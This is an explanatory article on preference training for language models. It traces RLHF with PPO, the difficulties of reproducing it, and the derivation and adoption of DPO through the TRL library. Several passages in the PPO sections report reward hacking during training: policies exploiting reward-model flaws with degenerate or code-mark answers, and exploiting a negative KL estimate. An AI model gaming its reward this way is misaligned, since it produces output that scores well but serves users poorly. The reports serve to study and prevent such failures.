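# Library integration and the rapid spread of direct preference optimization

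## Preference training and how a method reaches developers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in May 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that had helped to make ChatGPT a success. Within about a year, DPO had become the usual choice among developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It was easy to run, especially once a software library included it, and its inventors reported that it matched or beat RLHF. Either advantage could explain why it spread. Some related methods had only one of the two, so their history helps to distinguish between these explanations.

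### From example answers to preference pairs

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, whether or not the continuation is useful. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, followed by the governor of Florida and a series of dated web entries.

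Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for later work. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and hired contractors to write the answers.

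SFT gives a model examples of what to write but none of what to avoid. Preference training provides both, and people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an expert one. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In a typical pair from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer attributes the color to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

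Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. They had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Any later comparison of training methods that relies on human raters uses judgments about as noisy as these.

### The reward model and the RLHF objective

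In RLHF, the next step is to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of a prediction about the next token. Training it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

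Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to all of them changes nothing. Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives the scattering answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers the scattering answer, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 18% and the loss 1.70, and training would push the two scores strongly towards the right order.

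A reward model only roughly predicts people's preferences. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of labellers in their training group about 72% of the time, and the choices of other labellers about 70% of the time.

The last stage trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy, to write answers that score well. Maximising the score alone is risky. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, and an unrestrained policy can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore sets a penalty against the reward:

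maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The first term is the expected score of an answer y that the policy generates for a prompt x. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model before preference training, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence.

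For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Suppose the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the scattering answer. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the answer's score drops from 2.0 to 1.7. With β at 0.5 the penalty is 1.5 and the score drops to 0.5, no higher than the vague answer's score when its probability is unchanged. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point to get a higher reward.

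The original pipeline maximises this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. The term "RLHF" on its own normally refers to this version. DPO has the same objective but trains the policy directly on preference pairs with a single classification-style loss, so it needs no separate reward model.

### Offline and online training

Standard DPO is an offline method, meaning it trains on a set of answers fixed before the run begins. In online methods such as PPO-based RLHF, the current policy writes new answers during training, and these must then be scored. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) note in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that the program typically has to hold three or four models in GPU memory, and that it must generate text and run the reward model during training.

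The extra work provides feedback on the policy's own current answers. An offline run may train the policy on text that earlier or different models wrote. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as one of the main proposed reasons why methods like DPO might have a lower performance ceiling than online RLHF. The online/offline distinction is separate from the choice of loss, though, and researchers have built online versions of DPO that sample new answers from the current model.

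### What a trainer does for a developer

A paper gives developers equations and results, but somebody still has to write a program that runs on the machines they have. The loss is a short part of that program. In Lambert's lecture, the reward-model loss takes three lines of code. A developer also needs code to load the models, format conversations, batch examples, divide the work among GPUs, and record and save the results. The reference code for the direct preference optimization (DPO) paper has one file for the training loop and multi-GPU logic, another for processing datasets, configuration files for individual models, and three alternative ways to spread a model over several GPUs. Computing power was a smaller obstacle. The preference stage for a model of 2.8 billion parameters took 2 hours 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

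Errors in the surrounding code can spoil a training run without stopping it. Programs have to pad short answers to a common length, and many developers reuse the end-of-text marker as padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this because the training code then ignores the real end markers along with the padding, so the model does not learn to stop and often keeps writing.

A training library lets developers share this work. Its central component is the trainer, a ready-made class that runs one method from end to end. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a general class for language models, handles batching, padding, gradients and weight updates. The company also maintains TRL, an open-source library for training after pretraining, whose DPO trainer builds on that class. A preference example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* can be as small as the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen ending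 and "green" as the rejected one. If the developer names no reference model, the trainer uses the policy's initial state as the reference, and missing settings take default values. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* shows a whole run that needs a model name, a dataset name and a few lines of Python, or a single typed command.

None of this guarantees a good model. The dataset may be poor, or the default learning rate may be wrong for that model.

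### Four conditions for adoption

The suspicion that convenience can decide which ideas succeed predates DPO. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Her main example is deep neural networks. Most of their algorithmic parts existed decades before researchers widely accepted them, and in her account the delay lasted until graphics processors, built for video games, turned out to suit the arithmetic. She also argues that breakthroughs usually need several things to go right together, so an idea can fail because one is missing.

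Four conditions that might drive adoption of a preference-training method seem worth separating: the method is simple, a maintained trainer exists, a working recipe is public, and a fair comparison shows that the method is better. Each should produce somewhat different evidence if it drove adoption.

If simplicity alone were enough to make a method spread, similarly simple methods should have spread about as widely. Developers should also have started using each one soon after its paper appeared, without waiting for a library, because they can implement a simple method themselves.

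If library integration was decisive, use of DPO should have risen after its trainer was released, and equally simple methods without a trainer should have stayed obscure. A trainer alone is unlikely to be enough to make a method popular. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), TRL implements more than 75 methods, but only a handful are in the part of the library that Hugging Face promises to keep stable. Hugging Face decides which methods to promote to that part by weighing how much they are used against how much work they take to maintain. Popularity therefore leads to library support as well as resulting from it, so the date a trainer was first released is better evidence of integration's effect than the trainer's current status.

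A recipe is a dataset and hyperparameter values, such as β and the learning rate, together with a model that shows they work. If the lack of a recipe had been holding back adoption, we would expect adoption to stay low after the trainer came out, then jump when a team published a good model, followed by a series of models trained on the same data with similar settings.

To be shown superior, a method must get better results than the alternative with the same model, data and tuning effort. If such results drove adoption, they should come before developers switch, developers should cite them as their reason, and unfavourable results should slow a method's spread. Such comparisons are difficult to do well, partly because researchers can only test a method through a particular program that implements it. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) includes a middling case from automated research in which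 twelve programs written to the same specification scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on the same 160 test items. That range is only two items wide, but it shows that a gap of that size between two methods could come from the code alone.

The conditions affect one another. A simple method takes less work to add to a library, and once a trainer exists, more people can look for settings that work. Simplicity could therefore matter a good deal, mainly through its effect on the other conditions.

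### Dates and cases

A comparison published after developers had switched cannot have caused the switch. This is easy to overlook because favourable evidence tends to accumulate for methods that are already popular. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a class of models that gains recognition attracts more follow-up research, more tuning and better configurations, which produce better results. A strong score for DPO from 2025 might partly reflect two years of research and tuning that rival methods never had.

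By March 2024, Huang and colleagues were already describing DPO as one of the most widely used approaches without reinforcement learning, citing its implementation in TRL and its use in several well-known models. Later evidence cannot explain why developers adopted DPO, though it may explain why they kept using it or moved on from it.

One comparison, in the DPO paper itself, was available in time. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF. How much weight this deserves depends on how well they had tuned PPO. Developers may also have run tests they never published, so a gap in the public record does not prove that nobody checked.

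Hooker concedes that the counterfactual, whether an idea would have succeeded with different tools, is hard to model. Nobody can rerun 2023 without a DPO trainer. Comparing methods that met different conditions is a weaker test, all the more so because the later ones had to compete with DPO as an established default. Still, the cases differ in useful ways:

- PPO-based RLHF had strong published results and early library support, but developers outside the large laboratories struggled to reproduce it.
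- DPO was simple from the start and acquired a trainer and a public recipe within months.
- SLiC-HF and RRHF, from the same spring as DPO, also did without PPO and spread much less.
- KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it removes the need for pairs, and it had library support early.
- ORPO merges preference training with SFT and drops the reference model, which makes it in some respects simpler than DPO.
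- The makers of Llama 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO although they had the means to run PPO, so ease of use should have mattered less to them.
- GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method with more machinery than DPO, and it spread quickly all the same after the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

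## PPO-based RLHF: early in the libraries, hard to reproduce

Open-source developers could train language models with PPO about three years before DPO appeared, but the method did not become routine outside the large laboratories, in large part because so many parts have to work together in a single training step.

### One PPO step

In each cycle of PPO, the policy generates a new batch of answers, other models evaluate them, and the program adjusts the policy's weights, then discards the answers. In the summarization runs that Huang and colleagues published in March 2024, each batch held 512 answers and a full run used a million, so a run took nearly 2,000 cycles.

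An earlier study by Huang and colleagues, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (October 2023), contains a small example. The prompt is "usually", and the policy continues it with ", he would" (three tokens, counting the comma). Suppose the reward model scores this answer 0.4.

The program then works out the KL penalty token by token. In the example the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities is −0.33 for the comma, −0.04 for "he" and 0.64 for "would", so the policy has become keener on "would" than the reference model is. With β at 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's 2019 code, subtracting the penalty gives the three tokens rewards of 0.05, 0.01 and −0.10. The reward model's score goes to the last token, which brings its reward to 0.30. (The study's own text omits the minus sign at this point, which would turn the penalty into a bonus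 for drifting away.)

Most of the reward now sits on the final token, although earlier tokens may have done as much to earn it. To spread the credit, PPO uses a value model, also known as a critic, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better things went after it than the value model had predicted. The usual formula, generalized advantage estimation, works backwards from the end of the answer:

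δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + λ · A(t+1)

Here r(t) is the reward for token t, V(t) is the value model's prediction just before that token, and the prediction after the last token is zero. The general version also discounts later rewards, but both studies by Huang and colleagues switched discounting off. Suppose the value model predicted 0.20 before the comma, 0.25 before "he" and 0.10 before "would". If the δ values are 0.10, −0.14 and 0.20, and λ is 0.95, the advantages are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. The δ for "he" is negative because the prediction dropped after it. Its advantage is still positive because the answer ended better than predicted, and 95% of that final δ is added to the advantage for "he".

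The choice of λ is a compromise. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains that a λ of 0 relies heavily on the value model, so the model's errors pass straight into training, while a λ of 1 relies on the observed rewards, which vary widely between samples.

The last part of the cycle is the update that gives PPO its name. For each token the program computes ρ, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote the batch, and adjusts the policy to

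maximise min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. At the start, ρ is 1. The token "would" has an advantage of 0.20, so raising its ρ to 1.2 raises the objective from 0.20 to 0.24. Raising ρ further doesn't increase the objective, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If other changes had lowered ρ to 0.7, the minimum would be the unclipped value, 0.14, and training would still push the probability back up. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits drift from the reference model over the whole run.

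Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch before sampling again. The value model trains at the same time to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that follow.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

PPO in this form needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The first and last of these change during training, which makes them far more expensive to hold in memory than the two frozen ones. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* gives the arithmetic for a single model. Each parameter takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision, and a model in training needs another 8 bytes per parameter for the optimizer, the part of the program that keeps running averages in order to size each weight change. For four models of 7 billion parameters the same arithmetic gives:

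| Model | In training? | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 10 | 70 GB |
| Value model | Yes | 10 | 70 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 168 GB |

The A100, the standard data-center GPU of the time, has at most 80 GB of memory. The PPO total leaves out gradients, the intermediate results of each calculation and the memory used for text generation, so a real run needs noticeably more. Counted the same way, DPO needs 84 GB for the policy and the reference model.

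OpenAI's 2019 code saved memory by adding a value head, a small extra output layer, to the policy instead of using a separate value model. It therefore needed only three large models, which would reduce the total above to about 98 GB. TRL began as a re-implementation of that OpenAI work, according to *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), and its early PPO trainer also used a value head. But because the policy and the value predictions share most of their weights, training one can disturb the other. A shared model also cannot start its value predictions from a copy of the reward model, which Huang and colleagues (2024), using a separate value model, report can greatly improve the first updates to the policy.

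Even with these savings, training still requires generating text. Havrilla and colleagues say that generating answers can take up to ten times as long as one combined forward and backward pass, the basic calculation in ordinary training.

### Open PPO before DPO

TRL began in 2020 as a small library for steering a model towards text with a positive sentiment. It later grew to cover the full pipeline, and an older README for Hugging Face's *TRL* describes the library as covering every step from SFT through reward modeling to PPO.

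The research group CarperAI built a second library, trlX, for larger models. Its documentation, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, credits TRL as the inspiration and lists trainers for PPO and for ILQL, an offline method that needs less computation. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made RLHF a popular subject, Weights & Biases published a tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*, which uses the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to recreate OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. Its only numerical comparison of the finished models uses ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human summary, and the PPO model scored lower than the SFT model. OpenAI had seen the same pattern, and ROUGE is a poor guide to what people prefer, but readers had to judge from a few samples whether PPO had helped.

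The best-known of these early efforts is StackLLaMA, a tutorial Hugging Face published on 5 April 2023, less than two months before the DPO paper. It shows how to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, using users' votes as preference labels. To save most of the memory that full training would need, it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added layers. The frozen base model takes 7 GB in 8-bit form, and the policy and the reference model can share it. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues released the trained layers as *Llama-se-rl-peft* and added the code for the whole pipeline to TRL.

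By April 2023 a developer with one large GPU had a library, a dataset, code and an example model, but little assurance that a second attempt would go well. The *StackLlama* tutorial describes its model as the product of "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps". It also warns of sudden jumps in reward from answers that consisted mostly of the marks that open a block of code, because the reward model had learned that answers with code tend to rank higher. It reports that this happened only rarely, and leaves comparison with other models to the reader as a next step.

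The strongest results from this group of projects came from trlX. Havrilla and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the Reddit summaries and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, then asked people to choose between answers from the PPO model and the SFT model of the same size. For summaries, the 6-billion and 20-billion-parameter PPO models won more than 70% of the time. For dialogue, PPO won at least 60% of the time at every size. But the paper appeared in December 2023, seven months after DPO, and it lists difficulty of implementation and sensitivity to settings among PPO's limitations.

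Timing also complicates the comparison with DPO, because PPO's slow start before February 2023 may owe as much to a lack of demand as to difficulty. Few open developers wanted preference training before ChatGPT, and LLaMA, the first open-weight model that many of them thought worth training this way, arrived only that month. The period after mid-2023 is a better test of PPO's difficulty, and the reproduction studies from those months show the problems faced by people who did want to use it.

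### Reproducing OpenAI's results

Zheng and colleagues, from Fudan University and ByteDance, published their study of PPO in July 2023. With a standard version of PPO, they found that the training loss stabilized and the reward kept rising while both human judges and GPT-4 rated the answers worse. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Because neither the loss nor the reward revealed the problem, the team recommended monitoring three other quantities: answer length, KL divergence from the SFT model, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its own text. Collapsed models wrote longer answers with unusually low perplexity.

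The team then tested many published tricks for stabilizing PPO. Many helped at first but failed in longer runs. Only a penalty on the KL divergence or on the policy's entropy (the spread of its probabilities) kept training stable for long. The team combined the tricks that worked into a version called PPO-max, released the code, and reported that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave results comparable to ChatGPT's. They also found that the reward model's accuracy alone didn't show whether PPO would work. A reward model trained for only 200 steps was about as accurate as a fully trained one, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

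In October 2023 Huang and colleagues tried to run OpenAI's original 2019 code and match its results. They found one hardware configuration that worked, a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs. A single V100 ran out of memory, and so did eight 16 GB V100s. Eight of the newer A100s failed because the code depended on an old TensorFlow release that did not support them. Amazon was the only cloud company renting out the right machine, at $31.21 an hour. Part of OpenAI's data had also been corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar datasets.

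On the two simplest tasks, positive sentiment and vivid description, their new PyTorch code closely matched OpenAI's learning curves. They left out summarization, calling the training "time-consuming and brittle". Their one attempt at it with the old code took almost four days, which would cost close to $3,000 at Amazon's prices, and the policy overfitted.

Matching even the simple tasks required tracking down a difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of the Adam optimizer. Both include a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero, but they put it in slightly different places in the formula, so the same setting produces larger steps early in training under PyTorch. After two rounds of training with PyTorch's Adam, the token whose probability had risen most was 1.8 times as likely as before, compared with 1.2 times with TensorFlow's, and PPO clipped its updates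 4.4 times as often. This hardly affected the results with the small GPT-2 model, so a developer who tested the code on a small model first would have missed the problem. With the largest GPT-2, the KL divergence spiked to as much as 17.5 in one run.

The same lead author tried summarization again with a larger team in March 2024 and succeeded. Huang and colleagues trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, running each size four times with different random seeds. They used one learning rate throughout and did not search for better settings. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This was the first open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models gain more from RLHF. The trlX comparisons could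 not show this as directly, because they compared each model with an SFT model of the same size.

Two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters failed. They scored higher than the other two on the objective that PPO maximises, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and the text had degenerated into long strings of words with no spaces. The reward model is a likely cause. At 1 billion parameters it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. Still, the other two seeds used the same recipe and did not collapse in this way, so a developer who ran the smallest model once would have had an even chance of concluding that the recipe was broken.

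Huang and colleagues chose summarization partly because summaries are short and easy to judge. Their success therefore does not extend to the InstructGPT pipeline, which they describe as hard for the open-source community to reproduce.

### Errors that do not stop a run

The 2024 study lists 25 implementation details. Several of them concern mistakes that leave the program running and producing plausible numbers.

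Many training programs use dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step to prevent overfitting. This interferes with PPO, which depends on comparing a token's probability at two moments, because dropout changes the probability even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the logarithm of a token's probability is −1.0 on one calculation and −1.3 on the next, with the same weights. The ratio ρ is then 0.74, already outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The same noise affects the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

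Confusing padding with the end-of-text marker does more damage in PPO than in SFT. A model that never learned to stop writes answers without an end marker, and the reward model can't score them validly because it was trained to score answers only at that marker. Advice on padding conflicts. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL, in a copy from July 2024, recommends using the end marker as padding when generating text for PPO, and the trlX tutorial uses it as padding for the reward model. Either can be harmless if the rest of the program tracks where answers end. But a newcomer who also padded this way in SFT would get the failure that Huang and colleagues describe.

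The program must also read the reward in the right place. A reward model computes a number at every token, but only the number at the end marker is meaningful. In one of the study's examples, a summary ending "leave me alone?" has a score of 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". A program that reads the score two positions early still gets a number for every answer, and PPO will optimize that number instead. OpenAI assigned a fixed score of −1 to answers with no end marker. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends a similar penalty, but TRL applies it only if the developer sets a value.

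Even the KL penalty can end up increasing the reward if generation settings change how tokens are sampled. The program estimates the penalty from the tokens in each answer, assuming they were sampled from the policy's unmodified distribution. A setting that blocks the end marker until an answer reaches a minimum length, for instance, breaks this assumption and can make the estimate negative. Subtracting a negative penalty adds reward, and Hugging Face warns in the FAQ that exploiting this can be much easier for the policy than improving its answers.

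Developers also couldn't copy a settled list of good settings. Havrilla and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation significantly improved performance. Zheng and colleagues tried nearly the same thing and saw no difference. When Huang and colleagues normalized rewards in a related way, the summaries became shorter and did worse in GPT-3.5's evaluations, although the gap mostly disappeared among summaries of equal length. On the same Reddit data, β was 0.005 in trlX and 0.05 in the 2024 study. The models and reward scales differed, so all of these findings may be correct for the setups that produced them, but they are little help to developers with other setups.

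### Whether enough engineering solves the problem

These difficulties could be seen as ordinary engineering. Three open teams got PPO to work between 2023 and early 2024, and the 2024 recipe needed no search for settings. Later experience also supports this view. *RLHF roundup*, from the research newsletter Interconnects, reports that its author's group had a working PPO implementation after "a few short grad student weeks" and scored somewhat higher with it than with DPO on the same data.

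The reply shows that PPO could work outside companies like OpenAI, but it is less convincing about what a typical developer could do. The people who succeeded were specialists in reinforcement learning or in training large models, and they had good hardware. The 2024 study ran on Hugging Face's cluster of H100 GPUs. A few weeks of such specialists' time is reasonable for a research group that wants to study PPO, but it is a lot for somebody who just wants a better chatbot and can get one from a method with a single loss. The most reliable public recipe also came ten months after the DPO paper, too late for the developers who had switched in 2023.

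PPO's history therefore counts against the idea that a trainer in a popular library is enough to make a method spread. The early trainers saved users from writing the algorithm, but users still had to handle a second large model in training, generate text during the run, and notice when a rising reward meant that something had gone wrong. OpenAI's strong results did not make up for these difficulties, since they only showed what PPO could do when OpenAI used it.

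### PPO in TRL in 2026

Hugging Face has since rebuilt its PPO trainer based on the March 2024 study, replacing the value head with a separate value model. To test it, the company trained a 1-billion-parameter model from that study's SFT and reward models. GPT-4o mini preferred the result 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model. The trainer is now better than anything open developers had in early 2023.

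The PPO trainer is also no longer central to Hugging Face's TRL. In the August 2026 documentation, developers import it from a part of the library named "experimental". The June 2026 trainer list also labels PPO experimental, but not DPO. The library's opening description, which once described steps leading up to PPO, now lists SFT, GRPO, DPO and reward modeling. Usage helps decide a trainer's status, so the label is probably more a result of PPO's limited use than a cause of it. Online training has kept its place in the library. The list includes two online trainers without the experimental label, GRPO and RLOO, and neither needs a value model.

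## DPO: from the May 2023 paper to Zephyr and Tülu 2

DPO does not need a separate reward model because the RLHF objective has a closed-form solution, which Rafailov and colleagues turned into a loss for preference pairs.

### Deriving the loss

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reward r(x, y) were available for every possible answer. The policy that maximises the objective would then be

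π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and π*(y|x) is the best policy's probability for the same answer. π*(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) times a factor that grows with the reward, divided by the normalizing term Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

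To see why this policy is the best one, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

−β · KL(policy ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x)

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

In the first section's example, the scattering answer scored 2.0 and the vague one 0.5, a difference of 1.5. With β at 0.5, dividing that difference by β gives 3, so the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the scattering answer rather than the vague one by exp(3), or about 20. If the reference model writes the vague answer four times as often as the scattering answer, the best policy writes the scattering answer about five times as often as the vague one. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(15), or more than three million.

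Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 answers of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and that reward is β times a log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels. The last step is to replace π* with π, the policy in training, and to fit it to preference pairs in the way one would fit a reward model:

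loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

DPO thus applies reward-model training to the language model instead of a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the language model can represent any preferences a separate reward model could, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF holds for exact solutions and requires two assumptions that real training does not fully meet. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the data must determine the reward of every answer the policy might generate. A dataset with two answers per prompt is far from meeting the second assumption.

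### The loss in code, with numbers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so programs work with logarithms, which they can simply add up. DPO needs four such numbers for each pair. In PyTorch the loss can be as short as this:

```python
chosen_shift = policy_chosen - reference_chosen
rejected_shift = policy_rejected - reference_rejected
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * (chosen_shift - rejected_shift)).mean()
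```

RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* has a four-line version that does the subtractions in a different order.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected answer −58, and β is 0.1. The table shows the loss at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and in two possible later states.

| | Start | First case | Second case |
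|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability, chosen | −45 | −42 | −50 |
| Policy's log-probability, rejected | −58 | −60 | −70 |
| Shift from reference, chosen | 0 | +3 | −5 |
| Shift from reference, rejected | 0 | −2 | −12 |
| β × difference between shifts | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

In the first case, training has made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, as hoped, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47.

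Under this loss, each pair's effect on the weights is also proportional to σ(rejected answer's implicit reward − chosen answer's implicit reward), which is 0.50 at the start and 0.38 in the first case. A pair therefore has less effect once its chosen answer has a much higher implicit reward than its rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

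### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The second case has the lowest loss in the table, even though the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 5, making the answer about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. The loss fell because the rejected answer's log-probability dropped even more. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, so it can fall without the chosen answer becoming more likely.

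This happens in real training runs. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the model card for the first widely noticed DPO model, includes a training log. On held-out pairs, the average log-probability of chosen answers fell from about −254 to −299, while that of rejected answers fell from about −257 to −340. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* (November 2023) described falling reward figures in developers' own logs as normal.

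It is less clear whether this drop is harmless. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the two answers lose goes to answers outside the pair. Many of these may be rewordings of the chosen answer, which would do little harm. Others may be worse than the rejected one, and offline training cannot detect this, whereas PPO would eventually generate such answers and score them. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes this displacement of probability as a possible reason why online methods can outperform standard DPO, and adds that its exact effect in practice is not well known.

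### Memory and settings beside PPO's

By the previous section's count, DPO halves PPO's memory needs. It also has fewer settings that can go wrong.

| | PPO with a separate value model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | 4 | 2 |
| Models in training | 2 | 1 |
| Memory at 7 billion parameters | 168 GB | 84 GB |
| Text generation during the run | Every batch | None |
| Main settings | Learning rate, β, batch size, clipping range, λ, passes over each batch, sampling temperature, reward normalization | Learning rate, β, batch size, number of passes over the data |

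DPO can also train without keeping the second model in memory. The answers in the dataset never change, so a program can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, save them, and unload that model before training begins. Lambert puts the saving at half of peak memory. By the count used here, it is only 14 GB of 84, because a frozen model needs no optimizer memory. PPO can't compute these values in advance because every batch contains new text.

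Rafailov and colleagues published their default settings, which were a β of 0.1, a batch of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 1e-6. For summarization they raised β to 0.5. They say they did almost no tuning.

### What the original paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods on three tasks, each with a different model.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, had to continue the first few words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores instead of those of a learned reward model. Since both methods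 have the same objective, this is good evidence that DPO optimized it more efficiently, at least for a small model and a simple reward.

For summarization, the team trained GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, on the Reddit data that many of the PPO projects also used. In comparisons with human-written summaries, scored by GPT-4, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the text is). PPO's win rate fell much more as the temperature rose. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the comparisons with human summaries and PPO 26%.

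Human judges also compared the summaries, and preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about six percentage points even if all of them were independent. GPT-4's results on the same comparison depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked for conciseness. The team used the second prompt for its main results because it agreed better with human judgments overall.

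Dialogue was the task closest to what most open developers wanted, but it had the weakest comparison with PPO. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic but did not train a PPO model of its own. It tried a PPO model published by CarperAI's trlX project, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. The team then used a stand-in for PPO, a procedure that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer.

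In mid-2023, the paper gave readers reason to think DPO could match PPO on short, well-defined tasks. It did not directly test DPO on a general chatbot or on any model above 6 billion parameters, and it listed larger models as future work.

### From the paper to a trainer

The DPO paper appeared on 29 May 2023. Rafailov and colleagues released reference code that worked with any text-generating model in Hugging Face's format, with one stage for SFT and one for preference training. A developer with some experience could have used DPO without waiting for a library.

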